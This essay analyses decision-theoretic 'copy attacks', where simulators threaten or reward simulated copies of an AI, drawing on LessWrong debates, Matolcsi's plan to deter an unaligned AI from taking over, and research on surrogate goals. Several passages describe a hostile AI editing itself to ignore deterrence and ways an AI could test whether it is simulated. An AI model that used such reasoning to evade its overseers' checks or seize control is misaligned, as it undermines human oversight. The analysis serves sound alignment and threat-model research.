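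Schwarz also questions the claim that people who refuse do better. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Someone might set out to punish agents for following functional decision theory. A person who reasons causally but would enjoy ruining the blackmailer along with themselves is just as unattractive a victim. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

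The theory also has a technical problem. To evaluate a choice, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of what else would then be different. For the copy attack, there is therefore no settled way to work out how much b would change if the target's algorithm gave a different answer.

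Schwarz's objection applies less to an AI's designers than to Armstrong's keeper. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider which threats its character will attract. Designers can choose that character before any simulator has predicted the AI's behaviour. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such refusals as keeping commitments, which would make functional decision theory less of a rival to the standard theories. A keeper who has never thought about the problem has made no such commitment, so they have to rely on the more controversial claim that it is rational to act as though they had.

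### The race to commit

The argument for refusing assumes that the attacker adapts to the target. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, show how this adaptation can benefit the target. In one of their games, the player who could be simulated normally gets 1 and the potential simulator gets 2. If simulating is easy enough that the second player always does it, the first can commit to a move it would otherwise avoid. The simulator's best response then gives the simulated player 2 and the simulator 1. But in their model, simulators always respond in their own best interest and never carry out threats that would hurt them.

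An attacker can avoid this disadvantage by committing first. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a blackmailer who has already promised to threaten everyone, including those who have promised to refuse. The target then suffers the punishment, and the blackmailer wastes resources carrying it out. The reader concluded that anyone who might ever want to blackmail someone should announce now that they will ignore all promises to refuse.

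Dai asked why a target would bother to verify the attacker's commitment, when the target would be better off if the attacker couldn't make one. Another reader answered that the attacker might also have committed to punishing anyone who refused to inspect its code. Dai replied that a target who hadn't inspected the code would need some other reason to believe in this second commitment. Refusing to inspect the code is a good defence for a human keeper, who probably couldn't understand a proof of the attacker's commitment anyway. It is less reliable for an AI that might discover the commitment while modelling the attacker for some other purpose.

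*The Commitment Races problem* describes the wider difficulty. Agents who judge acts by their consequences have reason to threaten anyone who might give in, and to give in to threats they believe. They therefore want to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought their commitments through.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that updateless decision theory doesn't end this race. An updateless target won't let the attacker's commitment change its policy, but an updateless attacker can ignore the target's commitment in the same way. They are then playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If both expect the other to swerve, they crash. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's reply, because b depends partly on the attacker's policy, and the attacker may have chosen that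 policy without considering the target's.

Better ways to make commitments believable could worsen this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which would be more effective if hackers could prove they would restore a victim's data after payment. A simulator that could prove how it would treat the copies it runs would gain a similar advantage.

### An AI that edits itself first

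In 2010, a LessWrong commenter argued that a hostile AI could commit first and so defeat Nelson's plan to deter it. Before looking at the outside world, the AI could edit itself so that it no longer understood threats from simulators. Anyone who simulated the AI from the start would see it make the edit and be unable to deter it.

One reply was that the simulators could punish the copies anyway, and that an AI that foresaw this might decide not to edit itself. Another reader worked out when the edit would be worthwhile. Let P_b be the AI's chance of achieving its goal if it seizes control, P_g its chance if it complies with the simulators, and P_n its credence in being real. An AI that edits itself succeeds with probability P_b if it is real, but always fails if it is a copy. An AI that complies succeeds with probability P_g in both cases. It should therefore edit itself only if

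P_b × P_n > P_g.

Suppose seizing control would give the AI a 99 per cent chance of success and complying would give it 90 per cent. It should edit itself only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure that it is real. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is a copy, editing gives it a 49.5 per cent chance of success, so complying is much better. This is the yield condition again, with g = P_g and c = P_b − P_g. An AI that should yield therefore has no reason to make the edit, as long as the simulators punish copies that do.

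If the simulators never run copies of AIs that they expect to edit themselves, whether an AI should edit itself depends on its goals. An AI that wants as many of its copies as possible to succeed still loses something by editing itself, because copies that would have succeeded never run. An AI that cares only about what happens in base reality loses nothing, and it should make the edit because P_b is greater than P_g.

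### Threats and offers

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested ignoring threats but accepting offers that benefit both sides, and admitted that it wasn't clear how to derive this rule. The calculations above partly justify it. The yield condition is the same for threats and offers, but if the simulator runs copies only of targets that it expects to yield, it also matters whether a compliant copy is better or worse off than if it had never existed.

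A copy that gives in to a threat only avoids torture, so a policy of giving in loses the original's 500,000 and gains nothing. If the simulator instead offers each compliant copy a reward worth 1, a million copies gain 1,000,000 in total and the original loses 500,000. An updateless target that counts every copy equally should therefore refuse the threat but accept the offer.

By this test, Nelson's plan could count as an offer. Switching off a copy that refuses leaves it no worse off than if it had never run, while a copy that complies gets almost everything it wants. Even an AI with a firm policy against threats might therefore comply. In the 2010 discussion, one reader argued that deterrence is certain to fail only if all AIs edit themselves to ignore threats and every simulation meant to deter them counts as a threat.

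*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as a warning that someone will do something harmful that they would otherwise have no interest in doing. To apply this definition, the target has to know what the simulator would have done otherwise. One of Armstrong's readers imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them and then offers to stop in exchange for a concession. The target hears the same proposal whatever the AI's motive. It should refuse if the AI started the torture to get the concession, but if the AI simply enjoys torture, both sides gain from the deal.

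The distinction between offers and threats is even harder to draw when the simulators would have run the copies anyway, perhaps to study history. If they planned to switch off every copy at the end of the study, a promise to keep the compliant ones running is an offer. If they planned to keep all the copies running, saying they will switch off those that refuse is a threat. The target should refuse the threat if the simulators would drop the demand when they predicted a refusal, even though its policy can't prevent the copies from existing. In both cases the copies learn only that they must comply to survive, and a simulator making a threat has good reason to present it as an offer.

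### Limiting the harm when neither side gives way

Some researchers have recently looked for ways to make these conflicts less damaging without deciding who should give in. In Chicken, two players may each expect the other to swerve, in which case neither will accept a compromise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) addresses this problem by having the players commit beforehand to a substitute game with the same strategic structure but better results. In the paper's example, each player loses 9 in a crash in the original game but only 2 in the substitute, and no other outcome is worse for either player. Both should therefore prefer the substitute, whatever they expect the other to do.

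This requires binding promises from both sides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that the players can check afterwards. Even checking afterwards would be difficult in the copy attack, because the original may never find out how the simulator treated its copies.

Oesterheld and colleagues study a method that the target's owner can use alone. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob can give his AI a "surrogate goal", which makes it care just as much about the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob is not harmed if the rival carries out the threat. The researchers compared how language models responded to the two kinds of threat in 101 test scenarios. Extra training, or software that split the task into separate steps, made the responses match much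 better than instructions alone.

A target of the copy attack could similarly be made to care as much about the simulator wasting computing time as about its copies being tortured. The simulator would have to believe that the target really cared, and might still choose torture because both threats would work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making an agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, so that attackers prefer the harmless one.

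Current AI agents sometimes resist threats for a simpler reason. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to coerce another into giving its approval, for example by threatening to file reports against it. The second agent identified the coercion in 80 per cent of its refusals and stated in 77 per cent that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13 per cent of its refusals that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. None of the threats described involved copies, and most of the refusals seem to rest on the merits of the request. An agent that refused only for that reason might still give in to a threat large enough to change its assessment, whereas Yudkowsky's policy is meant to discourage anyone from making the threat.

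## The view that the target should act as though it is real

A policy of refusing protects the target only from attackers who respond to the policy. Another answer works even when the copies already exist and the target accepts that it is almost certainly one of them. On this view, the target should consider how much its choice matters in each situation it might be in. If the original's choice matters far more than all the copies' choices combined, the target should act as though it were the original.

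Dai took this position in 2010. He suggested that people consider themselves to be all of their copies at once and choose for all of them. Someone who thinks the original's choice has the most important consequences would then act mostly as if there were no copies. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes Michael Vassar, who made the same point with a comparison. A man who believes he is Napoleon may know that everyone else with this belief is in a mental institution. Vassar thought the man should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right, his actions matter a lot.

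### Matolcsi's bet

In his 2024 post on the Solomonoff prior, Matolcsi mainly blames the Oracle's bad advice about the aliens on the question people asked it, which was how likely their president was to approve. In base reality, the decision determines who gets large parts of the universe, but in a simulation that takes little compute, it affects only the few resources that the simulators have set aside. Matolcsi thinks people who care about the size of the consequences should weight each case by its importance, and so compare expected values instead of probabilities.

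While writing the post, Matolcsi concluded that he himself was probably in a short simulation. He imagines a civilisation that simulates the whole Earth to learn how people there think. Whenever someone starts thinking about the simulation hypothesis, the civilisation runs many extra branches that contain little besides that person. It later merges one branch back into the main simulation and ends most of the others. He therefore sees a decent chance that when he finishes writing, a message thanking him for his work will appear in the sky and his branch will end.

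But he wouldn't accept a friend's offer to bet $100 that he would see the message, because the winnings would be worthless to him if he were about to disappear. Money is worth more in a simulation of the whole Earth, where he could use it to help other simulated people, and most in base reality, where it could help humanity survive and settle the universe. He therefore bets almost as if he were certain to be in base reality.

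Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that he will see the message, and money is worth a thousandth as much to him if he does. If he bets $100 at even odds that he will see it, the chance of winning is worth 0.9 × $0.10, or 9 cents, and the risk of losing costs him 0.1 × $100, or $10. He should refuse the bet even though he is 90 per cent sure he would win it.

Ordinary bets can have the same problem. Matolcsi notes in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that ten dollars is worth little during hyperinflation, so a person's reluctance to bet on hyperinflation doesn't show that they think it unlikely. He usually avoids this by imagining a prize that is equally valuable whatever happens, such as a happy planet appearing far away. That doesn't work when the question is whether he is in a simulation, because it matters whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. He therefore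 refuses to give a probability for such questions and asks which decision depends on the answer.

### How much the original's choice matters

In the earlier example with a million copies and g = 1, a target that stood to lose a billion in base reality refused. Its choice there mattered a billion times more than in any one copy. Although it was 99.9999 per cent sure that it was a copy, 99.9 per cent of what depended on its choice was in base reality.

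The same weighting would correct the Oracle's advice. In the earlier example, the president's chance of approving was 0.95 after a war and 0.10 after giving in, and the simulators changed these to 0 and 1 in the copies. If approval counts a billion times more in base reality, war scores 950 million, while giving in scores 100 million plus 1 million from the million copies. The simulators would need more than 850 million copies to get the answer they want, whereas one copy was enough without the weighting.

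One of Matolcsi's readers suggested designing the Oracle to give accurate answers only to its makers in base reality, so that it would give no weight to how well it predicts in simulated copies. This would stop the attack completely, but the designers would have to specify base reality in terms that the Oracle could not misread.

The figure of a billion needs justification, because a future large enough to make the original's choice so important could also contain many simulations. Suppose the original's choice affects resources R, and simulators with equally large resources use a fraction f of them to run copies. If each copy's choice matters in proportion to the resources used to simulate it, the copies' choices have a total weight of f × R, and the original's choice matters 1/f times as much, however large R is. If each copy takes fewer resources, the simulators can run more copies, but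 each one matters less. If the simulators use a billionth of their resources on copies, the original's choice matters a billion times as much as all the copies' choices together.

This result depends on the simulators having no more resources than the original's choice affects. If they had a trillion times more, a billionth of their resources would outweigh the original's choice by a thousand to one.

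Tomasik thinks the copies matter more than people who focus on the distant future usually assume. Simulators can run many short simulations with the computing power that one long simulation needs, so most of our copies may be in worlds that end soon. If so, when a person helps someone today, all their copies do too, while attempts to influence the next billion years achieve little in the short simulations. Even a small chance that this is true makes short-term help look much better. He still roughly estimates that influencing the distant future is several orders of magnitude more important.

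Another of Matolcsi's readers objected that calculating an expected value still requires credences in different worlds. Matolcsi answered that a person can list the beings whose decisions correlate with their own, estimate the effect of each decision and add up the results. This still requires estimates of what the world contains, but the person doesn't have to decide which of those beings they are.

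### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2011) works out this way of choosing in detail in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. His agent decides using the probabilities an outside observer would give to each possible world, its own values, and the fact that identical agents choose alike. It assigns no probability to being one copy or another.

Armstrong uses the term "linking" for a restriction on the choices that two agents can make together. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For example, two identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so, but if both believe they will choose differently, they will still choose alike and be wrong. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

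Armstrong illustrates the theory with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in tails on waking should be one half or two thirds. Armstrong instead asks how much she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

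If she wants money for a cause, she should add up the results of every purchase. Buying at a price of x gains her 1 − x twice after tails and loses her x once after heads, so the expected gain is

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x.

She should buy at any price below about 67p. If she cares instead about the average welfare of the versions of her that wake, the expected gain is 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, and she should pay no more than 50p. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so the price she will pay depends on her values.

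If Beauty is selfish, the price she will pay depends on what she counts as herself. Under what Armstrong calls physical selfishness, she values only one particular body and gets nothing from a world where only an identical copy exists, so she pays up to 67p. Under psychological selfishness, she ignores the other version when both exist but values whichever version exists when there is only one, so she pays up to 50p. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, because a selfish agent that could change its definition of itself would have a reason to do so.

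The same differences appear in the copy attack when the target isn't sure that the copies exist. Suppose it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the attacker has run a million copies, with g = 1. A target that adds up the welfare of all its copies expects to gain 100,000 and lose c by yielding. A target that averages their welfare expects to gain about 0.1 from the chance that the copies exist and lose 0.9c from the chance that it is alone. The limits below are the largest losses to the original at which each kind of target would yield.

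| What the target values | Largest loss at which it yields |
|---|---|
| Only results in base reality | 0 |
| Itself, defined psychologically | about 0.11 |
| The average welfare of its copies and the original | about 0.11 |
| Itself, defined physically | 100,000 |
| The total welfare of its copies and the original | 100,000 |

If the original would lose 1,000 by yielding, a target that values the total yields, while one that is psychologically selfish or cares only about base reality refuses. Sleeping Beauty gets the same deal whenever she wakes, but in the attack the original loses by yielding and the copies gain. The limits for selfish targets therefore hold only if the target gives equal weight to being in each position, which the theory alone doesn't require.

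The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions earlier gave the same two limits, 0.11 and 100,000, because they lead to different credences. In Armstrong's theory, the two limits come from differences in what the AI values, which a designer can choose.

A target that values the total is as easy to bluff as one that accepts self-indication, but Armstrong sees nothing absurd in its reasoning. In the Presumptuous Philosopher case, a philosopher bets at enormous odds that the universe has a huge population. If he is right, a trillion trillion philosophers like him win the same bet, so the odds make sense if he cares about all of them. A psychologically selfish philosopher would bet at even odds.

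Averaging protects the target only if the average includes few others. Armstrong shows that if Beauty averages over a large population, she will pay almost 67p for the coupon. By the same reasoning, a target that included eight billion other people in its average would yield at almost any loss below 100,000.

### Whether the copies should sacrifice themselves

In the 2010 discussion of Nelson's plan, one LessWrong commenter said they would answer a threat against their copies with "Bring on the torture!" They reasoned that nobody could torture them if they were the original, and that as a copy they would accept some suffering to help the version whose success mattered. They expected their copies to agree, because the copies would share their goals.

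Another reader asked why simulations shouldn't matter, since an uploaded person is as real as anyone else. The commenter replied that the difference was strategic and not about moral worth. A simulation depends on the computer that runs it, so someone who wins inside the simulation but loses outside it has still lost. The commenter compared this to someone who enjoys a daydream while their body starves.

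A third participant suggested treating the argument as a discount, which means giving a copy's fate a low weight, w. Even if w is 0.001, a million copies with g = 1 count for 1,000 in total, so complete self-sacrifice requires w to be zero.

The best reply to the commenter was about the AI's goal, which in that discussion was to finish a calculation. If a copy finishes it, a real machine has gone through every step, even if the copy is wrong about what year it is or who built it. Switching the copy off would therefore prevent something that both the copy and the original want. The AI has no reason to discount the copies' success, so it should take the threat seriously.

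The commenter conceded that this goal made the distinction less clear, but thought the AI might want something more physical, such as storing the result in a particular place. If so, finishing the calculation inside a simulation would not achieve the goal. The commenter also distinguished benefits such as pleasure, which are just as good in a perfect simulation, from accomplishments such as friendship, which depend on things outside one's own experience.

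### Where the view fails

An AI that values its own reward signal or experience is the clearest exception, because a copy's smaller influence on the world doesn't make its reward count for less. A later comment on Dai's 2010 proposal describes a similar case, in which a person can switch on a device that will give them pleasure if they are in a simulation and pain if they are in base reality, or the reverse. Nothing else depends on the choice, so the importance of base reality doesn't settle it, and the person still has to decide how much the copies' experiences count.

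A target that values experience might not value a million identical experiences a million times as much as one. Matolcsi offers Beauty a choice on each waking between eating a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and eating one if a random number falls below p. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If eating it twice is no better than eating it once, she is indifferent when p is about 0.38. Matolcsi's view is somewhere in between.

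A target that took the second view could treat a million identical tortures as one and yield only if g was greater than c. But the copies have to match only until they choose. After that, the attacker could punish each one differently, and the target would have to count every punishment.

The view also fails when simulators reward their copies outside the simulation. Matolcsi accepts this. He thinks a target should ignore copies in tiny simulations, but that a promise of resources outside the simulation, such as his own offer of ten planets, is "a fair deal" that should influence it. Such rewards require a lot of resources, because together they have to exceed what the original gives up. Threats against a target that values experience can require far fewer, because the simulators only need enough computing power to make the copies suffer.

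Simulators in a universe with far more resources might easily be able to provide the payment. Matolcsi acknowledges that some simulated decisions could therefore matter more than decisions in small base realities. As a first approximation, he still assumes that important decisions matter much more in base reality, because he expects base realities to be much bigger overall than the simulations within them.

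In an infinite universe, the target must decide how much weight to give each world and moment before it can compare the totals. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), the last post in a series by Matolcsi, treats this as a value judgement. He divides his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and moments, and limits how much each way can contribute to the total. If one way has a weight of 2 per cent, discovering a hundred times more stars doesn't raise its weight to 200 per cent. Ever larger promises couldn't sway a target with such limits, but the limits would also apply to what it could achieve in base reality.

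### Dai's change of mind

In 2025, Dai wrote that he now considered influence through his simulated copies about as important as influence in base universes. This was partly because he had come to think that there are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and therefore more simulations containing him than he had assumed. He had already suggested in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that people might be able to leave some of these simulations, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the computer running them. A copy that got out could affect the richer universe outside.

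Dai had also thought of more motives for running simulations. In 2010, people mainly discussed simulators who were curious about their ancestors. He added curiosity about aliens, research into what kinds of superintelligence exist, a search for philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism. Simulators might also want to trade with civilisations they can't contact, by predicting what those civilisations would do in return.

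Dai's third reason was that he had been fortunate in ways that seemed more likely if he was in a simulation. His last was that humanity was doing badly. He thought people had become more likely to build advanced AI without key decision-makers paying attention to important philosophical and strategic ideas, which made trying to influence base reality less valuable. When another commenter asked how anyone could reason about more powerful universes, Dai agreed that it was very difficult and called his view a best guess.

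In the yield condition, Dai's first two reasons increase N, the third increases the credence in being a copy, and the last reduces c. If N × g and c are about equal, a modest number of extra copies could change the target's decision. But the simulators Dai describes have many different motives, so they may not all want the same thing.

The change has had little effect on what Dai does. He now writes partly for possible simulators, hoping his ideas will interest some of them even if people here ignore them. Matolcsi also thinks some of our influence comes through large simulations, but that this should change little for now. Simulators looking for trading partners would want to see a civilisation survive and prove trustworthy, which is worth doing in base reality anyway. A target under attack can't assume that the same choice is best in both cases, because the attacker has deliberately made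 the best choice for a copy differ from the best choice for the original.

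## Whether an attacker can make copies the target cannot tell from itself

Each of these answers assumes that someone could make the copies, and how hard that would be depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with the target's software and a record of its inputs can copy it exactly. An attacker that has never had contact with the target must guess which AI to copy, and Nate Soares argued that having to guess would ruin the attack.

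### Copying exactly

Armstrong's human keeper would be very hard to copy. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, counting each firing of a neuron or synapse as one operation, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, simulating a million keepers in real time would use every computer on Earth, and simulating a thousand years of torture would take a thousand years. The boxed AI would also have to work out the structure of the keeper's brain from a text conversation.

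A digital target presents neither problem. Its mind is already a file, so anyone who has the file and the target's current state can start a second instance, which takes no more computation to run than the first. If the AI uses random numbers to choose its words, an exact copy must use the same numbers.

The attacker still has to supply what the copy observes and how the world responds to its actions. A recording of the original's inputs is enough for any period the original has already been through, because an exact copy will act as the original did, so the recorded responses will fit its actions. The attacker has to invent responses only if it wants the copies to face a decision that the original hasn't reached yet.

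Researchers who train AI agents already build tools that could do this, because real environments are often slow, expensive or risky to practise in. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that in such cases agents should do most of their training and testing inside a learned simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web search, Android phones and software engineering. Its developers used it to simulate about 4,000 environments for training agents.

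In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), simulating an environment with a language model cost 1 to 68 cents and took 11 to 49 seconds per record. At those prices, generating a separate record for each of a million copies would cost $10,000 to $680,000. But exact copies receive the same inputs until they decide, so an attacker could generate each simulated response once and give it to all of them.

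These simulators make mistakes. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of an agent's work instead of running it, and acknowledges that the predictions can differ from the real ones. An error reveals the simulation only if the target can compare it with something it already knows. In Matolcsi's story of the Oracle, the simulators have even less to fake, because the Oracle hears only one sentence from the farmer who objects to its advice.

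### Guessing which AI to copy

A distant superintelligence has neither the file nor the recording, and neither do the descendants of humanity in Matolcsi's plan, who would reward simulated AIs for sparing people. Both have to spread their copies over all the AIs they think might exist. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that this makes the copies almost worthless.

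Each yes-or-no fact that the simulators don't know doubles the number of candidates, so k unknown bits leave 2^k of them. If the simulators run N copies and spread them evenly, the expected number of copies of each candidate is

N × 2^(−k).

With a billion copies and 40 unknown bits, this ratio is 10^9 divided by about 1.1 × 10^12, or about 0.0009. A target that accepts this calculation would think it has about a 0.09 per cent chance of being a copy. It should yield only if a copy gains more than about 1,100 times what the original loses, so Matolcsi's ten planets for one would be far too little. The simulators would need 1.1 trillion copies to average one per candidate, and every further unknown bit would double that number.

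Soares thought that even a very advanced civilisation might be left with 1,000 unknown bits. He compared its task to studying a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. A plausible current arrangement of the particles is easy to describe, but it is much harder to find one of the rare arrangements that would lead back to the corner if time ran backwards. Simulators could likewise invent any number of plausible civilisations, nearly all of which never existed.

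### Seventy-five quantum events

Matolcsi's plan also needs worlds in which humanity succeeds and can run the simulations. Soares considers such worlds under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which an event with even odds splits history into two equally weighted branches. If humanity loses here and 75 such events would have had to go differently for it to win, the winning branches have 2^(−75) of the weight, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. Soares estimates that the survivors would then struggle to acquire a single star for the losers, even if they traded away all their matter.

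He later explained that 75 marks the point at which survivors no longer have the resources to provide a star, and is not an estimate of how close humanity is to winning. His best guess was that saving a doomed world from its position in 2024 would take more than 75 events, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He also warned against treating a 20 per cent chance of success as meaning that 20 per cent of branches succeed. People may be unsure about an outcome that will be the same in nearly every branch.

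Matolcsi replied that the count should start earlier, from 200 years ago, because the simulators only have to come from a civilisation similar enough that his making the proposal is evidence that they would make it too. They don't have to be the same people as those who lost. Soares agreed that 75 events would very probably be enough if they could occur 50 years back, because small quantum differences affect who is born.

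But starting earlier makes the guessing harder. Very few survivors split off recently enough to know whom they want to save. More split off long ago, but they have many more lost civilisations to consider and can't easily tell which ones existed. Soares imagined that one in a billion related branches survives, which is about 30 bits, and that the survivors still have more than 50 bits of uncertainty about whom to save. Together these exceed 75 bits, so the survivors still don't have enough to offer a star.

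Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used Soares's career to argue that the 75-event figure was far too pessimistic. Suppose Soares was born because of a chance event 35 years ago, and his life's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by only one in ten billion. That event then changes the outcome in far more than 2^(−75) of branches. Even over ten years, an illness that cost him a week of work would change the risk by about one in ten trillion, which is almost four billion times 2^(−75).

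Soares answered that his pessimism was about worlds that are already doomed, while he works for the sake of worlds where his choices can still matter. This makes his position consistent, but it supports Matolcsi's argument if the AI can't tell which kind of world it is in. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity succeeds in a tenth of branches, and otherwise expects almost no successes. Its overall probability of success is then about one in a thousand. The simulators would have to give up about 1,000 planets in total for each planet spared, which is a lot but far less than all their matter.

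### When the unknown bits cancel

Matolcsi's main reply to the guessing problem was that simulators don't need to copy any particular AI, because they can sample from the AIs that civilisations like ours are likely to build. He imagined two AIs, one that wants paperclips and lives in base reality, and one that wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation. Neither can tell whether it is the simulated one. The simulated AI will receive ten planets if it gives up one, while the real AI will get nothing in return for giving one up. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, although neither is a copy of the other.

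Sampling also addresses Soares's worry that survivors wouldn't know whether to reward an AI with paperclips or giant gold obelisks. The simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. If their sample is accurate, a real AI can expect its values to be as common among the rewarded AIs as among the AIs that take over real worlds. Turchin similarly suggested in the discussion that simulators who get one AI wrong may get another right, so if simulators in many branches take part, their mistakes need not leave any AI out.

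The bits the attacker doesn't know can cancel out of the odds. Suppose the real AI's memory contains a random 40-bit number, and the simulators run a billion AIs that each have a random number of their own. The chance that any of them shares the real AI's number is only about 0.0009. But the real AI can't treat its number as evidence that it is real, because each simulated AI was just as likely to get that number. For any given number, the expected count is 2^(−40) real AIs and 10^9 × 2^(−40) simulated ones. The factor of 2^(−40) cancels, so the odds are still a billion to one that an AI with that number is simulated.

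Matolcsi applies this to everything an AI observes. Suppose evolved life builds a friendly AI in half of all branches, and each success leads to two simulations of a hostile AI taking over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so he thinks an AI that has taken over should assign a credence of 2/3 to being simulated. The AI also knows its planet's gravity, how many eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. Matolcsi thinks each of these details is equally surprising whether the AI is real or simulated, so the credence stays at 2/3.

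The cancellation fails if the simulators guess too broadly. Let real AIs be spread evenly over 2^r possibilities and simulated ones over 2^s, including all the real possibilities. Each real possibility then has

N × 2^(−(s − r))

times as many simulated instances as real ones. With a billion copies and a guess that is 40 bits too broad, the ratio is again 0.0009. Soares's sum therefore depends only on the extra uncertainty that the simulators add, however many bits it takes to describe the AI.

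Even this penalty applies only if the target can tell real possibilities from merely plausible ones. If it can't, an AI in an invented world looks as real to it as one in a world that physics would produce, so it has to count all N. Soares argued that an AI may assume it has an orderly past going back to the big bang, because that is by far the simplest explanation of what it sees. But a billion simulated AIs could make the same assumption and be wrong.

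Elga's indifference principle covers only predicaments that feel the same from the inside. Sampled AIs have different memories and surroundings, so the principle doesn't settle whether a target can tell itself from its copies. Matolcsi must also assume that these differences are not evidence of being real, while Soares must assume that the target can extract such evidence from them. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that even an enormous superintelligence could never run a universe from its start to find a particular being. This limits both the simulators and a target that wants to check whether physics would produce its history.

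Matolcsi proposed a bet on the question, and while he and Soares were working out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument about guessing was wrong. He accepted that simulators could keep their guesses close to reality, for instance by waiting until real aliens nearby were about to launch a hostile AI and using that AI as their sample. He also accepted that hostile AIs should take the offer if the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs' values don't differ predictably from real AIs' values.

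He still doubted that the simulators needed to hide. They could get the same result openly, by paying an alien AI one star for its makers and giving the makers another, as by secretly testing the AI and paying it two stars for giving its makers one. He also thought a superintelligence would be hard to fool in practice, and that the simulators' bargaining power would fall sharply if they couldn't fool it. The guessing problem is therefore most serious when the target is very capable.

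### Whether the target could notice

How closely a simulation has to match reality depends on where the target comes from. If an AI was copied from the real world, the simulation has to fit its memories of that world. An AI that has always been in a simulation has nothing to compare it with. In the 2010 discussion of Nelson's plan, one reader suggested that such an AI would not know how much detail to expect, because it would be less detailed than a real AI.

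A search for flaws has to be extremely reliable to help against a large number of copies. Let d be the probability that the search would reveal a flaw if the target were a copy. If the target finds nothing, its odds of being a copy fall from N to 1 to

N × (1 − d) to 1.

Suppose there are a million copies, and the target runs a search that would reveal a copy 99.9 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the target is a copy fall from 1,000,000:1 to 1,000:1. If g equals c, the target should still give in. With a single copy, the same result would lower the odds to 1:1,000, and the target could refuse.

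An AI could test whether it is in a simulation by using so much computing power that a simulator couldn't keep up. In the comments on Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson credited this idea to the writer Gwern. The simulator would have to deter the AI from trying the test or fake the result of the calculation. Faking is harder when the AI can check an answer with little computation, for example by multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a larger one. But a simulator could also slow down the whole simulation without the AI inside noticing. The test would also fail on one of Matolcsi's real planets under an artificial sky, because the AI's computers there would actually do the calculations.

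Physics might offer a better test. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilisations, describes a quantum effect that an ordinary computer would need exponentially more work to simulate. Our universe produces such effects, which could be evidence that it isn't running on an ordinary computer. Their consistent absence would suggest that it is. But the simulator might have a quantum computer, and a target that only reads about an experiment can't rule out a forged report.

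*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that our universe can't be a simulation, because a complete theory of physics contains truths that no algorithm can capture. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that a truth we can't prove need not stop a computer from calculating what happens next. To rule out simulation, someone would have to find a physical process that no ordinary computer could carry out even in principle, and nobody has. Even if the original argument succeeded, it would protect a target very little, because an attacker has to reproduce only the target's observations.

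The simulator can also interfere with the search itself. Matolcsi thinks it very unlikely that a young AI could become confident that it is real, because simulators could alter its senses and even its thoughts. They could, for example, make it wrongly calculate that humanity had only a tiny chance of building a friendly AI. A real AI that reached the same conclusion would then have reason to distrust it. Matolcsi isn't sure this would be ethical, and suggests the gentler method of simulating unusually disorganised civilisations so that the AI suspects others did better.

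*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* goes further by describing hypothetical simulators who remove evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic. Such interference would make d close to zero, so a search that found nothing would hardly change the odds. It would also make all the target's other conclusions less trustworthy, including its estimate of how many copies exist.

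Matolcsi doesn't rely on deception alone, because his plan also forbids testing. An AI breaks the rule if, before binding itself to spare people, it does any of the following to find out whether it is in a simulation:

- It builds successors smart enough to see through the simulators' deception.
- It begins settling space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to model a much bigger world.
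- It runs calculations or experiments that it expects to be very expensive for the simulators.

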